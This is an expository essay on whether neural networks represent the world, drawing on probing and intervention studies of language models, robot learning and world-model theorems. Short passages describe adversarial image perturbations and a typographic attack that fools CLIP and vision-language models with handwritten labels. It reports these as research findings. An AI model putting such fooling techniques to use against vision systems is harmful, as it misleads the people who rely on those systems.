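### Patterns people cannot see

Tiny changes to a photograph can alter a network's answer even when people notice no difference. In 2019, Andrew Ilyas and colleagues argued that such changes often affect patterns that really do predict the right answer. Suppose that a picture x belongs to one of two categories, which the label y marks as +1 or −1, and that a feature assigns the picture a number f(x). The feature is useful if, on average:

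y × f(x) > 0

A feature is robustly useful if the average stays above zero after the most harmful small change to each picture. If the average is 0.3 but small changes can lower it to −0.2, the feature is useful but not robust.

To test whether a network can learn from fragile features alone, Ilyas and colleagues took small photographs from ten categories, altered each one slightly so that a trained network put it in another category, and gave it that category's label. In one version, every altered dog still looked like a dog but had the label "frog". A new network trained only on this set classified 43.7% of unaltered photographs correctly, compared with 10% by chance. A network that had learned from the visible objects would have classified real dogs as frogs. When the experimenters chose the new labels at random, the network trained on them classified 63.3% of unaltered photographs correctly.

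The hidden patterns must therefore occur in real photographs of frogs. When the network labels an altered photograph of a dog "frog", it has correctly detected a pattern that usually goes with frogs, and it is wrong only if its state represents frogs rather than the pattern. This is the distality problem again, because the pattern in the image is a nearer cause of the state than the animal is. In a later blog post, Coelho Mollo and Millière suggest that networks may represent things that match no human concept, and these patterns are a plausible example.

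This explanation doesn't cover every altered picture. In 2019 Preetum Nakkiran showed that some alterations fool one network but not others, and that a new network trained on them learns nothing about ordinary pictures, so they look like plain mistakes by the first network. People can also detect the patterns to some extent. In a 2023 experiment by Vijay Veerabadran and colleagues, people had to say which of two altered pictures looked more like, for example, a cat. They chose the one altered towards that category more often than chance, even when no pixel had changed by more than 2 levels out of 255.

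Training against such attacks has helped but hadn't solved the problem by 2024, when Brian Bartoldson and colleagues set a record of about 74% correct answers on attacked pictures from the same ten categories. They estimated that people would score only about 90%, because some alterations had changed what the picture showed. In those cases, the network's unexpected answer may not be an error.

### The apple labelled "iPod"

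CLIP, which OpenAI released in 2021, learned from 400 million pictures and their captions. One part of it turns a picture into a point in a space, and another does the same for a caption. Training moves matching pairs together and other pairs apart. If s(i, j) is the scaled similarity between picture i and caption j, training increases:

exp(s(i, i)) / Σⱼ exp(s(i, j))

To classify a picture, a user supplies a list of phrases, and CLIP compares the picture with each.

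Gabriel Goh and colleagues used CLIP to compare a photograph of a Granny Smith apple with a list of phrases. The phrase for the apple scored 85.6%, and "iPod" scored 0.4%. When they stuck a handwritten "iPod" label on the apple, the scores became 0.1% and 99.7%. These percentages only compare the phrases on the list. CLIP multiplies its similarities by 100 before converting them to percentages, so a difference of 0.07 makes one phrase more than 1,000 times as probable as another. The network's states may therefore still have carried information about the apple.

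The same researchers found units that each respond to one thing in many forms. One unit responds to photographs of people dressed as Spider-Man, to drawings of the character and to the written word "spider". The most obvious description of this unit is a disjunction, "Spider-Man or his name".

On the internet, a picture containing the word "iPod" is very likely to have a caption about iPods, so training favoured this response and it would be odd to call it a malfunction. A person who reads the label also thinks of an iPod without believing that the apple is one, just as someone asked about Fido thinks of a dog. The state may therefore mean that iPods are relevant to the picture, which is true. The mistake comes from using that state to identify the object in the picture.

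Newer systems connect an image network to a language model, so a user can ask separately what the object is and what the label says. Misleading labels still affected leading systems in a 2025 test by Justus Westerhoff and colleagues, who used 1,162 photographs of objects with handwritten notes beside them. Systems with larger language models were less vulnerable and better at understanding the writing, so recognising the word as a word seems to prevent the error.

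### What human labels select for

Researchers built the collection of photographs that AlexNet learned from by paying people to check whether pictures from the internet showed a given category. Curtis Northcutt and colleagues estimated in 2021 that at least 6% of the labels in the collection's main test set were wrong. Scattered mistakes matter little, because a network can't predict them. But if the labellers always mistook polecats for ferrets, training would reward the network for making the same mistake, and a network that correctly told the two animals apart would score worse.

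Feedback from labels trains the network to predict what people would call a picture. The presence of a ferret explains the network's success only if we add that people usually label ferrets correctly. Shea's test is based on the most direct explanation of success, so by that test the output unit represents something like "people would call this a ferret". That content is still about the world and can be false. Earlier units depend less on labelling habits. If everyone started using "ferret" for polecats, engineers would have to retrain the output unit, but an edge detector could stay as it was.

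The result would be different if the feedback came from the animals. A network could use a camera to decide when to close a henhouse door, and adjust its weights whenever a hen disappeared. Polecats and ferrets both eat hens, so this feedback would not train the network to distinguish them, whatever people called them. Its states would acquire the function of detecting predators without human labels.

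### Robots and the argument about cameras and bodies

Coelho Mollo and Millière argue that a machine's state can be about a thing only if it has a causal link to that thing, which may be indirect, and a history in which selection or learning favoured the state for carrying information about it. They argue that senses and a body are neither necessary nor sufficient for this, and a camera, for example, can provide the causal link but not the history.

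When an untrained network is connected to a camera, its activations depend on the scene as directly as those of any trained network, and some of its units will correlate with dogs by chance. But no feedback has favoured those units, and nothing they did would count as an error. This is a strong argument that a direct causal link isn't enough for representation, at least if representations must be able to misrepresent.

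Their conclusion about CLIP is less secure. They doubt that its states are about the world, because training rewarded it only for matching pictures with captions. The example of the apple with the label is consistent with this. But they also suggest that training on text alone can sometimes produce states about the world, when keeping track of the world is an efficient way to predict the text. The same reasoning should apply to CLIP, because a state that tracks apples is an efficient way to match thousands of different pictures with thousands of different captions.

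Their example of a body that adds nothing to a language model's states is SayCan, a Google robot from 2022. The language model estimates how useful each of the robot's skills would be for an instruction, a separate controller estimates how likely the skill is to succeed at that moment, and the robot chooses the skill with the highest product of the two. If someone asks for help with a spilled drink, "pick up the sponge" might score 0.5 for usefulness but 0.1 for success, because no sponge is within reach. "Go to the table" might score 0.3 and 0.9. The products are 0.05 and 0.27, so the robot goes to the table. The outcome doesn't change the language model's weights, so the model's states gain no new functions from the robot's movements.

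That is true of the language model, but not of the whole robot. The controller learned from successful and failed attempts to handle objects, so it meets both of Coelho Mollo and Millière's conditions. In their blog post, Coelho Mollo and Millière ask whether the model, a planning module or the whole system has content. In SayCan, the controller's states are the ones most plausibly about the sponge.

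Vision-language-action models instead use one network to turn a camera image and an instruction into a robot command. RT-2, which Google DeepMind introduced in 2023, started as a network trained on images and text from the internet. Its developers then trained it on recordings from robots, with each movement written as a string of whole numbers between 0 and 255, so that it could produce commands as if they were text. In situations that were not in the robot recordings, RT-2 succeeded 62% of the time, compared with 32% for its predecessor.

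Coelho Mollo and Millière think this kind of training strengthens a network's connection to the world, because it selects states that help the robot handle things. But RT-2 and OpenVLA, a similar model from 2024, learned by imitating people who operated robots by remote control. The error score measured how far the network's command differed from the person's, not whether the robot picked up a cup. In this respect the operators' movements are like labels, although recordings of successful grasps at least depend on where the cup was.

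Some later systems do learn from outcomes. In November 2025 the company Physical Intelligence described π*0.6, a model that learns from recordings, human corrections and its own attempts. A second network estimates whether each action made success more likely, and training favours the actions that did. If the robot gets a cup's position wrong and closes its gripper on air, that failure affects the weights. This is the clearest case so far of an artificial network whose states acquire functions from their effects on physical objects.

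In a comment on the blog post, Wojciech Kryszak objected that engineers also tune ordinary industrial controllers until they work, and asked why those wouldn't have content too. A supporter of Shea's theory could accept that a controller that learns from feedback represents the temperature or speed it controls. This content would be simple, and the controller wouldn't need to understand anything to have it.

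Learning through a body doesn't remove the disjunction problem either. *LIBERO-PRO*, a 2025 benchmark by Xueyang Zhou and colleagues, changed the objects, their positions and the instructions in a standard set of simulated tasks, of which vision-language-action models had completed more than 90%. In some of these tests, success fell to zero. The models kept making the same grasping movements when the experimenters replaced the target with an irrelevant object, and even when they gave a nonsense instruction.

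During training, the bowl had always been in roughly the same place, so a state that guided the arm could as easily have represented "the usual place" as "the bowl". Feedback from outcomes would not have separated the two, because reaching for the usual place always worked. Moving the bowl separates them. If a robot keeps learning while people rearrange the kitchen, it will reach for the usual place and find nothing there, and that failure can change what its states detect. An image classifier with fixed labels is trained on such a case only if someone puts it in the training set.

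## Internal maps in language models: decoding and intervention, from 2021

A text-only model's inputs, outputs and training data are all text, so it lacks the direct causal link to a cup that a robot has when it learns from its own failed attempts to grasp one. Since 2021, researchers have nevertheless found activation patterns in such models whose arrangement corresponds to colours, cities, dates and the squares of a game board. Some of these studies only decode a property, meaning they work it out from the activations. Others change the activations and check whether the output changes to match. If it does, that is much better evidence that the model uses what the researchers found.

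### Decoding colours, places and dates

The usual tool for decoding is a linear probe, which predicts a number from a weighted sum of activations:

prediction = w₁h₁ + w₂h₂ + … + b

The h's are the activations of one layer after the language model has processed a word or name. Researchers leave the model unchanged and choose the weights w and the constant b so that the probe's predictions come as close as possible to known values, such as the latitudes of several thousand cities. They then test the probe on cities they left out of the fitting.

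In *Can Language Models Encode Perceptual Structure Without Grounding?*, Abdou, Kulmizev and colleagues (2021) took 330 colour samples that 51 people had named and placed each one in CIELAB, a three-dimensional space in which distances reflect how different colours look to people. They could then give a word such as "violet" the average position of the samples people called violet. They ran sentences containing each word through three language models, including Google's BERT, and compared the activation patterns with the colours.

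The researchers first compared the similarities among the patterns for the 18 most common colour words with the similarities among the colours themselves. With matched sentences, the correlation in BERT's best layer (Kendall's τ) was 0.24, which means that about 62% of pairs of similarities were in the same order in both sets and the rest were in opposite orders. The match is modest, but it was no longer statistically significant when the researchers shuffled the colours' positions.

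A linear probe did better. Abdou and colleagues scored it by the share of the variation in colour that it explained, minus the share a probe could explain when they assigned the colours at random. BERT's best score was 0.76. Simple counts of which words occur near one another scored 0.70 to 0.72, so most of the structure the probe found was already available in those counts.

Roma Patel and Ellie Pavlick tested a model's behaviour instead of its activations. According to Yetman's *Representation in large language models* (2025), they gave a GPT model 60 examples that matched colour names with numerical codes, all from one part of the spectrum, and asked it to name colours from another part. The right name was among its three most probable answers 34% of the time. When they rotated the whole system of codes, so that every code had a new name but the relations among the colours stayed the same,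 the figure was 36%. When they assigned codes to names at random, it was 13%. The model's answers therefore depended on relations among colours and not only on memorised pairs, although the experiment doesn't show where in the network those relations are.

Gurnee and Tegmark (2023), in *Language Models Represent Space and Time*, looked for a literal map. They ran names such as "Caspian Sea" and "Fenway Park" through Llama-2, a family of language models from Meta, and trained linear probes to predict coordinates and dates. They scored the probes by R², which is 1 for perfect predictions and 0 for always guessing the average. In the largest model, with 70 billion weights, the results on new names were:

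| What the probe predicted | R² |
|---|---|
| Coordinates of places around the world | 0.91 |
| Coordinates of places in the United States | 0.86 |
| Coordinates of places in New York City | 0.36 |
| Release dates of songs, films and books | 0.89 |
| Years in which historical figures died | 0.84 |
| Dates of news headlines | 0.75 |

The New York places included many obscure ones, such as individual schools and bridges. Replacing the weighted sum with a small neural network, which is a more flexible probe, hardly improved the results.

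The arrangement can be curved rather than a straight line or a flat sheet. *Probing for Representation Manifolds in Superposition* (2026) used Gurnee and Tegmark's data on the smallest Llama-2 model. Its probe searches for smooth functions of the year that a weighted sum of activations can predict, instead of predicting the year directly. It found a curve along which release dates from 1950 to 2020 appear in order, and a similar structure for places in the mainland United States.

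### Why a successful probe is not enough

*Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure* (2020) proves that, under a mild assumption, a model's activations carry exactly as much information about a linguistic property of a sentence as the sentence itself does. This limits what probes can show, and similar reasoning applies to places. Anyone with an atlas can find Lyon's latitude from its name, so a powerful enough probe could find it from any activation pattern that identifies the name, using geography stored in the probe rather than the model.

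A linear probe is too simple to contain an atlas, but it can still supply some of the geography. Gurnee and Tegmark explain how this could happen. Suppose that three units have an activation of 1 when a place is in France, Japan or Brazil respectively, and 0 otherwise. Researchers could then train this probe:

latitude = 46h₁ + 36h₂ − 10h₃

The probe puts every French place at 46° north, every Japanese place at 36° north and every Brazilian place at 10° south. These predictions are fairly good, but the model represents only which country each place is in. Its internal patterns for the three countries are all equally far apart, like the input codes in Hinton's family-tree network.

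To test for this, Gurnee and Tegmark left a whole country out of the probe's training data and then used the probe to locate places in that country. For each place, they measured the share of other places that the probe put closer to its true location than the place itself. This averaged 7% when the country was in the training data and 16% when it wasn't, compared with 50% by chance. The probe usually put a missing country in the right direction from the others, but in the wrong position. Gurnee and Tegmark call this weak evidence for a map, since the model might instead have units for larger regions that cross borders. The evidence is better for dates, where leaving out a whole century raised the error for historical figures only from 11.5% to 11.9%.

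Even if the model does contain a map, it might not use it. Later units compute weighted sums, as a linear probe does, so they could use any information the probe can decode, but Gurnee and Tegmark say that decoding doesn't show whether they do.

### Harding's three criteria

Harding, in *Operationalising Representation in Natural Language Processing*, turns widely accepted philosophical conditions on representation into experiments. An activation pattern represents a property if it meets three criteria:

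1. Information: the activations carry information about the property. The test is whether a probe succeeds on new inputs.
2. Use: the system uses this information to perform its task. The test is to remove the information, leave everything else unchanged, and see whether the output gets worse.
3. Misrepresentation: the activations could, at least in principle, be wrong about the property. The test is to correct them on an occasion when the model fails, and see whether the output improves.

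When a researcher alters a model's information about a property, the change in the output has to fit that property. Suppose a model continuing "the man with the children" gives "is" a probability of 99% and "are" 1%. If the researcher removes the information about whether the subject is singular or plural, the probabilities should move towards 50% each. If the model switches to "was" instead, its output may have got worse, but the researcher has probably disturbed information about tense.

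This kind of side effect is hard to avoid, because the same units carry information about many properties. Harding recommends also training probes for other properties and checking that their predictions stay roughly the same after the intervention. It also helps to use several probes for the target property, because later layers may not decode it the way any one probe does.

Harding illustrates the third test with the sentence "John danced waltzes across the room". If BERT wrongly judged it ungrammatical, a researcher might suspect that the model was treating "waltzes" as a verb. If that is the reason, changing the activations so that probes classify "waltzes" as a noun should make the model more likely to accept the sentence.

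*Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs* (2024), which proposes its own requirements for attributing beliefs to language models, treats Harding's third criterion as redundant. Yetman rejects it, arguing that representation alone doesn't explain success. A driver who holds an accurate map of Toronto upside down will reliably get lost, and one whose map is right only about the highways will do well on the highways. These examples show that success also depends on how a system uses a representation, but they don't count against requiring that error be possible. Both drivers have maps that could be wrong about Toronto, which is all Harding requires.

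### Editing an Othello board

The best-known intervention was on a small language model that Kenneth Li and colleagues trained in 2022 only on transcripts of Othello games. In Othello, players place black and white discs on a 64-square board and flip each other's discs. A transcript is a list of moves such as F5 D6 C3. It doesn't record who holds each square, and a disc can change colour many times after a player places it.

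According to Yetman, the best model's moves were legal 99.99% of the time. Li and colleagues then retrained it without a quarter of the game tree, the set of all possible games. When they tested it on the full range of games, 99.98% of its moves were legal. Many of the test positions had never occurred in training, so the model cannot have been looking up memorised positions.

The researchers trained probes to tell whether each square was black, white or empty, and the best had an error rate of 1.7%. Goldstein and Levinstein point out in *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?* that such a probe, rather than the model, might recover the list of moves from the activations and compute the board from them. The concern was reasonable because the successful probes were small neural networks, while linear probes got more than 20% of the squares wrong.

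Li and colleagues changed the model's activations until the probe read one square differently, for example as white instead of black, and let the remaining layers run as usual. They then compared the model's predicted moves with those that would be legal on the board with that square changed. The predictions contained an average of 2.68 errors without the edit and 0.12 with it. The method worked just as well for boards that no legal game could produce, where editing reduced the average from 2.59 errors to 0.06.

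This meets the second criterion convincingly, because the output changed as the rules of Othello require. The edits also produce misrepresentation. After one edit, the model's state fits a board with a white disc where the real game has a black one, so the model predicts moves that are illegal in the real game. But the researchers caused that error themselves. Harding's test would be to take an illegal move that the model made without intervention and prevent it by correcting the model's internal state for a square.

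In 2023 Neel Nanda, Andrew Lee and Martin Wattenberg found out why the linear probes had failed. The model codes a disc by whether it belongs to the player who is about to move, and not by its colour. Let "owner" be +1 for that player's discs and −1 for the opponent's, and let "turn" be +1 when Black is to move and −1 when White is. With black as +1 and white as −1:

colour = owner × turn

No weighted sum of two numbers equals their product in all four cases, so a linear probe for colour can fail even if the activations contain both numbers. Linear probes for the owner were about 99% accurate. The researchers could also edit the board by adding a direction to the activations or subtracting one. So the activations represent the board by owner, which suits the model's task, while the original probes were trained to decode the same information as colour.

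Later work supports the finding. In 2025 Yifei Yuan and Anders Søgaard trained seven other language models on Othello and found that they learned similar board features. However, Goldstein and Levinstein cite 2024 evidence from Lin and colleagues that the original model chooses some of its moves by a collection of rules of thumb, which it uses alongside its model of the board.

### Moving cities and changing capitals

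Interventions on models trained on ordinary text have given less clear results. Gurnee and Tegmark found single units in Llama-2 whose activations tracked dates or places. One unit's activation correlated at 0.77 with the release dates of songs, films and books. They gave the model sentences that named a work and ended "was written in 19", fixed this unit at different values, and recorded which digit the model predicted next. Changing this unit alone changed the predicted decade for all three famous works they tried. They repeated the test with nine other units from the same layer for comparison.

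The researchers also set some of these units to zero. For one unit that followed location, the predictions that worsened most were codes for types of climate. For another, several of the worst-affected predictions were the word "Europe" at the end of phrases such as "one of the oldest cities in". Both results make sense if the units carry geographical information. But when they set the unit from the decade experiment to zero, many of the worst-affected predictions were titles of songs and albums. That unit may therefore affect more than dates, a side effect that Harding's checks are meant to catch.

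Chen, Gan and colleagues (2023), in *More than Correlation*, changed whole activation patterns instead of single units. They trained probes to predict a city's latitude and longitude from the activations of GPT-Neo, a language model with 1.3 billion weights. They then changed the activations in small steps, either towards or away from the pattern for which the probe would predict the true location, and asked the model to complete sentences of the form "Paris is located in the country of".

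Pushing the activations away from the true coordinates reduced the model's accuracy to nearly zero, while pushing them closer raised it by only 0.18 percentage points. Chen and colleagues suggest that the model was already close to its best possible performance, so more accurate coordinates could improve it only slightly.

The large drop is weaker evidence than it looks. Nothing limits how wrong a probe's prediction can become, so 80 steps in the wrong direction may have produced activations unlike any the later layers normally receive. Such activations can make a model fail whether or not it uses coordinates. Random changes would be a useful comparison. Chen and colleagues found that random changes made no difference, but this was in a separate test of a country classifier they had trained on GPT-Neo's last layer.

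In a more specific test with the same classifier, the researchers changed the activations for Tokyo so that the probe would output the coordinates of Buenos Aires. As expected, the classifier's scores for Argentina and Brazil rose and its scores for Japan, China and South Korea fell, but the change was too small to alter its answer. Chen and colleagues' results therefore give some support to the second criterion and only weak support to the third. Williams adds that the researchers varied only the match with real geography, so they couldn't tell whether a match with patterns in text would explain the results better.

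Jack Merullo, Carsten Eickhoff and Ellie Pavlick studied a relation instead of a location. In their 2024 experiment, which Williams describes, a language model was given an example that matched France with Paris and then had to name the capital of Poland. At certain layers, the network added a vector to its activations that changed the output from "Poland" to "Warsaw". When the researchers added the same vector to the activations for other countries, it changed "China" to "Beijing" and "Somalia" to "Mogadishu".

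This closely fits the definition of structural correspondence. Let R hold between two activation patterns when adding the vector to the first leads to the second, and let S hold between a country and its capital. The network applies R in its own processing, so R isn't just a relation that a theorist has listed. But the correspondence is partial. In many cases the vector moved the right capital up the model's ranking without making it the answer, and in 37% of cases it had no effect. The failure rate was lower for some other relations, such as that between a verb and its past tense.

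Goldstein and Levinstein describe a 2025 study in which Anthropic researchers traced how Claude 3.5 Haiku combines separately stored facts. When asked for the capital of the state that contains Dallas, the model activated features for Texas before answering "Austin". When the researchers replaced these with features for California, the model answered "Sacramento".

### Counting characters along a curve

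In October 2025, Wes Gurnee and colleagues, by then at Anthropic, published *When Models Manipulate Manifolds*, the most detailed account of how a model uses an internal map. They studied how Claude 3.5 Haiku predicts line breaks in fixed-width text, such as old printed documents. The model has to estimate how many characters the current line already contains, compare this with the length of earlier lines, and judge whether the next word will fit. It receives text in pieces of several characters each, so its input doesn't include the count.

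The researchers averaged the model's activations for each count from 1 to 150. The averages lay in order along a curve that twists through about six dimensions. Different features were active along different stretches of the curve, much as different place cells in a rat's brain are active when the rat is in different places.

The curve has a purpose. If the counts lay on a straight line, the reading along any direction would only rise or only fall from one end to the other, so no direction could pick out a count in the middle. On a curve, one can. Suppose, as a simplification, that the counts lie on a circle and that each character adds 2 degrees. For points at angles θ and φ on a circle of radius 1, the dot product is:

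cos(θ − φ)

The dot product is highest when the angles are equal. A count of 70 is at 140 degrees and a line width of 80 is at 160 degrees. If part of the network turns the count by 20 degrees, the angles match and the dot product is 1. At a count of 40, the turned point is at 100 degrees and the dot product is only 0.5. The dot product therefore peaks when ten characters remain.

Gurnee and colleagues found that some attention heads, the parts of a language model that compare activations from different positions in a text, work in roughly this way. These heads twisted the curve for the count until it lined up with a curve for the line width. When the researchers replaced the part of the activations that carried the count with the average for a different count, the model's line-break predictions changed accordingly.

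They also caused errors without editing the model's activations. When they inserted "@@", which programmers use to mark changes in code, into a line, these heads attended less to the previous line break, and the model became less likely to break the line in the right place. Most other pairs of characters had much less effect. This is a good candidate for ordinary misrepresentation, since the error came from the input and not from an experimenter's edit.

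Unlike many earlier studies, this one also identifies a process that operates on relations between vehicles. Mallory argues in *Formats of representation in large language models* that attention heads make such relations usable because they calculate dot products between activation patterns. However, characters are part of the model's input, so this map doesn't bear on whether a text-only model can represent anything beyond text.

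By Harding's criteria, the studies compare as follows:

| What the model tracks | Information | Use | Possible misrepresentation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Colours of colour words | Yes | Not tested on activations | Not tested |
| Places, in Llama-2 | Yes | Suggestive, from single units | Not tested |
| Release dates, in Llama-2 | Yes | Yes, for one unit | Yes, by editing |
| Squares of an Othello board | Yes | Yes | Yes, by editing |
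| Coordinates of cities, in GPT-Neo | Yes | Some evidence | Very weak evidence |
| Capitals of countries | Yes | Yes, but no effect in 37% of cases | Not tested |
| Characters in a line | Yes | Yes | Yes, from misleading text |

### Good predictions without a coherent map

A model can pass tests like these, which each check one property, and still lack a coherent map. In 2024 Keyon Vafa and colleagues trained language models on turn-by-turn directions for taxi journeys in New York City. The models' next turns were legal nearly 100% of the time, and in the model trained on shortest routes, a probe could identify the current junction with 91% accuracy.

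Vafa and colleagues then applied two tests based on the Myhill–Nerode theorem from formal language theory, which implies that two sequences lead to the same state if and only if they allow exactly the same continuations. If two taxis reach the same junction by different routes and have the same destination, a model with a coherent map should accept the same onward routes for both. The model trained on shortest routes did so in only 10% of cases. If the taxis are at different junctions, the model should identify which routes are open to one and not the other, but it identified only 20% of these differences.

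The researchers also reconstructed the street map that the models' routes implied. It contained streets in impossible directions and flyovers that don't exist. These flaws affected navigation when the researchers forced detours. Replacing 1% of the turns with other legal ones reduced the share of valid journeys from nearly 100% to about two thirds.

These results show that a successful probe for location doesn't establish a coherent map of the streets, though networks may still be able to learn one. A model trained on random journeys did much better on both tests and handled detours better, probably because it had seen far more of the possible turns. The researchers also tested Othello models. One trained on randomly generated games, as Li and colleagues' best model was, did well, but one trained on championship games did not.

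A partly accurate map may also be enough to explain why a system succeeds only some of the time. Shea judges a correspondence by how closely it held when it helped the system succeed. The taxi model's map could be accurate along common routes and wrong elsewhere, which would explain both the model's good performance on ordinary journeys and its failures after a detour. To confirm this, researchers would have to change the map inside the network and see whether the routes changed with it.

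In 2025 Vafa and colleagues asked a similar question about physics in *What Has a Foundation Model Found?* They trained a network on simulated solar systems until it predicted the planets' positions almost perfectly. Newton explained such orbits with a single law of gravity, so they then trained the network a little further to see whether it could predict the forces on the planets, but it did badly. The equations that best summarised its predictions made no physical sense and changed from one sample of solar systems to another.

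The network had evidently learned to extend orbits without using Newton's law. This is evidence that it lacked a map of forces, but not that it lacked a map of positions. The result may also depend on how the network learned. In *From Kepler to Newton* (2026), Ziming Liu and colleagues report that networks trained on orbits learned to encode forces when they could use only the most recent positions. When they could use a longer history, they fitted the shape of the orbit instead.

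In the 2025 study, researchers also took a network that had learned Othello and trained it further to reconstruct the board. It often got squares wrong, but in ways that left the same next moves legal. Its states may therefore have represented something closer to "these moves are legal now" than to "this square is black". Evidence from simpler systems points the other way. Goldstein and Levinstein describe a 2024 experiment in which Adam Shai and colleagues trained networks on sequences from random processes with hidden states. The activations carried information about the future beyond the next item, and their arrangement matched the probabilities of the hidden states. The experiment shows that this extra information could be decoded, but doesn't establish that the networks used it.

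Akarsh Kumar and colleagues showed in 2025 that a network's output can reveal little about its internal organisation. They studied small networks that each draw one picture by computing the colour of every point from its coordinates. Some came from Picbreeder, a website where visitors bred pictures over many generations by choosing the ones they liked. The researchers then trained new networks in the ordinary way to draw the same pictures, including one of a skull.

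The two networks drew almost identical skulls but were very different inside. Changing a single weight in the bred network could open and close the mouth or make one eye wink, whereas in the trained network it usually distorted several unrelated parts of the picture at once. Kumar and colleagues call the trained network's organisation fractured and entangled, and they suspect that large language models have it too. Their direct evidence comes only from networks that each draw a single picture and never have to apply what they have learned to anything new.

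## Proofs that capable agents must model their environment, 1970 to 2026

The bred and trained networks drew the same skull in very different ways, so success at a single task doesn't guarantee any particular internal organisation, though success at many tasks might. Several researchers have tried to prove that an agent can't do well in a wide enough range of situations without a model of its environment. If they are right, representation without structural correspondence may be possible in principle but rare in capable systems. But *An Introduction to World Models for Generalist Agents* (2026) points out that the term "world model" is still ambiguous, and the proofs don't all use it in the same way.

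### The good regulator theorem

Roger Conant and W. Ross Ashby published the best-known early proof in *Every Good Regulator of a System Must Be a Model of That System* (1970). A regulator responds to a system to keep the outcomes under control. In one of their examples, a hunter shoots at a pheasant. The system is the bird and the gun, the disturbances include the wind and the bird's angle of flight, and the regulator is the hunter's brain.

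Conant and Ashby counted regulation as successful when the outcomes vary as little as possible. They measured this variation by its entropy, where p(z) is the probability of outcome z:

H(Z) = −Σ p(z) log₂ p(z)

Suppose half of all days are cold and half are hot. Heating a room brings it to 20°C on a cold day and 35°C on a hot one, while cooling brings it to 5°C on a cold day and 20°C on a hot one. A regulator that heats or cools at random produces 20°C half of the time and each of the other temperatures a quarter of the time, so the entropy of the temperature is 1.5 bits. A regulator that heats on cold days and cools on hot ones always produces 20°C, so the entropy is zero.

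The theorem is that the simplest regulator with the lowest possible entropy has one fixed response to each state of the system. To prove it, Conant and Ashby suppose that an optimal regulator sometimes produces two different outcomes from the same state. Shifting probability from one outcome to the other, in whichever direction makes them more unequal, would lower the entropy, so the regulator wasn't optimal after all. Every response that an optimal regulator makes to a given state must therefore lead to the same outcome. Keeping one of these responses and dropping the rest makes the regulator simpler without changing its results. Its response is then a function of the state:

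response = h(state)

Conant and Ashby called such a regulator a model of the system, and concluded that a brain must learn by forming models of its environment. But Richens and Everitt (2024) note in *Robust agents learn causal world models* that the function can be trivial. For example, if a deep cellar stays at 12°C regardless of the weather or the heater, the simplest optimal regulator leaves the heater off every day, yet it would still count as a model of the weather. The post *thoughts on the good regulator theorem* calls the main theorem "correct but trivial".

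Even when the responses do vary, the theorem doesn't require relations among them to match relations among the system's states, so it establishes at most the minimal correspondence that any detector has. It also concerns only the regulator's behaviour, not what is inside it. Conant and Ashby recognised part of the problem. They described a series of models from a table-top replica of Chartres Cathedral to a subway map and beyond, and found no natural point at which things stop being models. They also accepted that some equally successful regulators are not models in their sense, though these are needlessly complex.

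Later writers have tried to improve the theorem. *A Generalization of the Good Regulator Theorem* covers outcomes that depend partly on chance. In *Fixing The Good Regulator Theorem*, John Wentworth argues that an information bottleneck can force a regulator to construct a model internally, because a regulator with limited room to store its observations must keep whatever helps it control the system and discard the rest.

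### Agents that adapt to changed conditions

Richens and Everitt of Google DeepMind proved a stronger result about agents that keep making good decisions when their environment changes. In their example, a doctor moves to a ward where patients have had a treatment that cures some diseases and causes side effects. To assess these patients well without trial and error, the doctor has to know how the treatment, diseases and symptoms affect one another.

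The proof works by presenting an agent with different mixtures of changes and finding the mixture at which its decision switches. Suppose that overwatering makes a plant's roots rot with an unknown probability p. A grower must decide whether to discard each plant without seeing its roots. Discarding a rotten plant earns one point, discarding a healthy one loses a point, and keeping a plant earns nothing. The grower knows that someone has overwatered a share q of the plants and cured all the others of rot. The chance that a plant is rotten is q × p, so the grower should discard plants when this is more than 0.5. If the grower switches from keeping to discarding at q = 0.625, then:

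p = 0.5 / 0.625 = 0.8

The changes matter because they separate causes from correlations. Rotten roots may turn a plant's leaves yellow, so yellow leaves are normally a good sign of rot. But if someone dyes the leaves of healthy plants yellow, a grower who relies on that correlation will throw those plants out.

Richens and Everitt show that if an agent makes the best decision under every mixture of such changes, its decisions determine the complete causal model of everything that affects its score, including things it never observes. For an imperfect agent with small regret (the gap between its average score and the best possible one), the error in the model recovered from its decisions is at most roughly proportional to the regret, although weak causal links may be impossible to detect. Conversely, a good causal model is enough to work out good decisions.

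The proof requires the agent to cope with a very large set of changes, though the agent may know what has changed. It also assumes that the agent's decision doesn't alter the conditions its score depends on, and that the best decision isn't the same in every environment. It allows for rare exceptions, such as a factor that makes the score more variable but never changes its average. An agent could ignore that factor and still make the best decisions.

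### Agents that reach distant goals

*General agents contain world models* (Richens, Abel and colleagues, 2025) proves a result about agents that can pursue many goals in one environment. The environment has a finite number of states, each reachable from every other, and the probabilities that govern it don't change. The agent always knows the current state and never acts at random. In this proof, a world model is an estimate of the probability that a given action in one state will lead to another state.

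Suppose a robot's push opens a stiff door 70% of the time. A researcher who doesn't know this figure can estimate it by giving the robot a choice of two goals, each with a different first move. One goal is to open the door at most r times in ten pushes, and the other is to open it more than r times. When r is 6, the robot has a 35% chance of achieving the first goal and a 65% chance of achieving the second. When r is 7, the chances are 62% and 38%. An ideal robot therefore switches from the second goal to the first when r reaches 7. It would switch there only if the true probability were between about 0.65 and 0.74. With 100 pushes instead of ten, the range narrows to between 0.694 and 0.704.

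Real agents make mistakes, so Richens and colleagues assume a maximum failure rate δ. The agent's chance of achieving any goal must be at least 1 − δ times the best possible chance. The depth n of a goal is the number of subgoals in its longest sequence. If P is the true probability and P̂ is the estimate, then:

|P̂ − P| ≤ √(2P(1 − P) / ((n − 1)(1 − δ)))

For the door, where P is 0.7, the largest possible errors are:

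| Goal depth | No failures beyond the unavoidable (δ = 0) | Half the best possible chance (δ = 0.5) | A tenth of the best possible chance (δ = 0.9) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 11 | 0.20 | 0.29 | 0.65 |
| 101 | 0.06 | 0.09 | 0.20 |
| 1,001 | 0.02 | 0.03 | 0.06 |

So even an agent that usually fails must have learned a good deal about its environment if it does this well at very long tasks. Rare events are an exception. If P is 0.01, the error bound for a perfect agent at depth 101 is 0.014, which is larger than P, so the agent need not have learned that the event can happen.

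Short-sighted agents are another exception. An agent whose only goals are to reach some state with its next action just needs to know which action is most likely to succeed. A robot might push rather than pull because pushing works better, but an observer couldn't tell from that choice whether pushing works 20% or 90% of the time. Richens and colleagues prove that one cannot derive useful limits on these probabilities from the choices of an ideal short-sighted agent.

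They also tested agents in a random environment with 20 states and five actions. Every agent failed completely at some goals, which violates the theorem's assumption about failure rates. The procedure still recovered the probabilities with a low average error, and the error fell as the agents became able to pursue longer goals.

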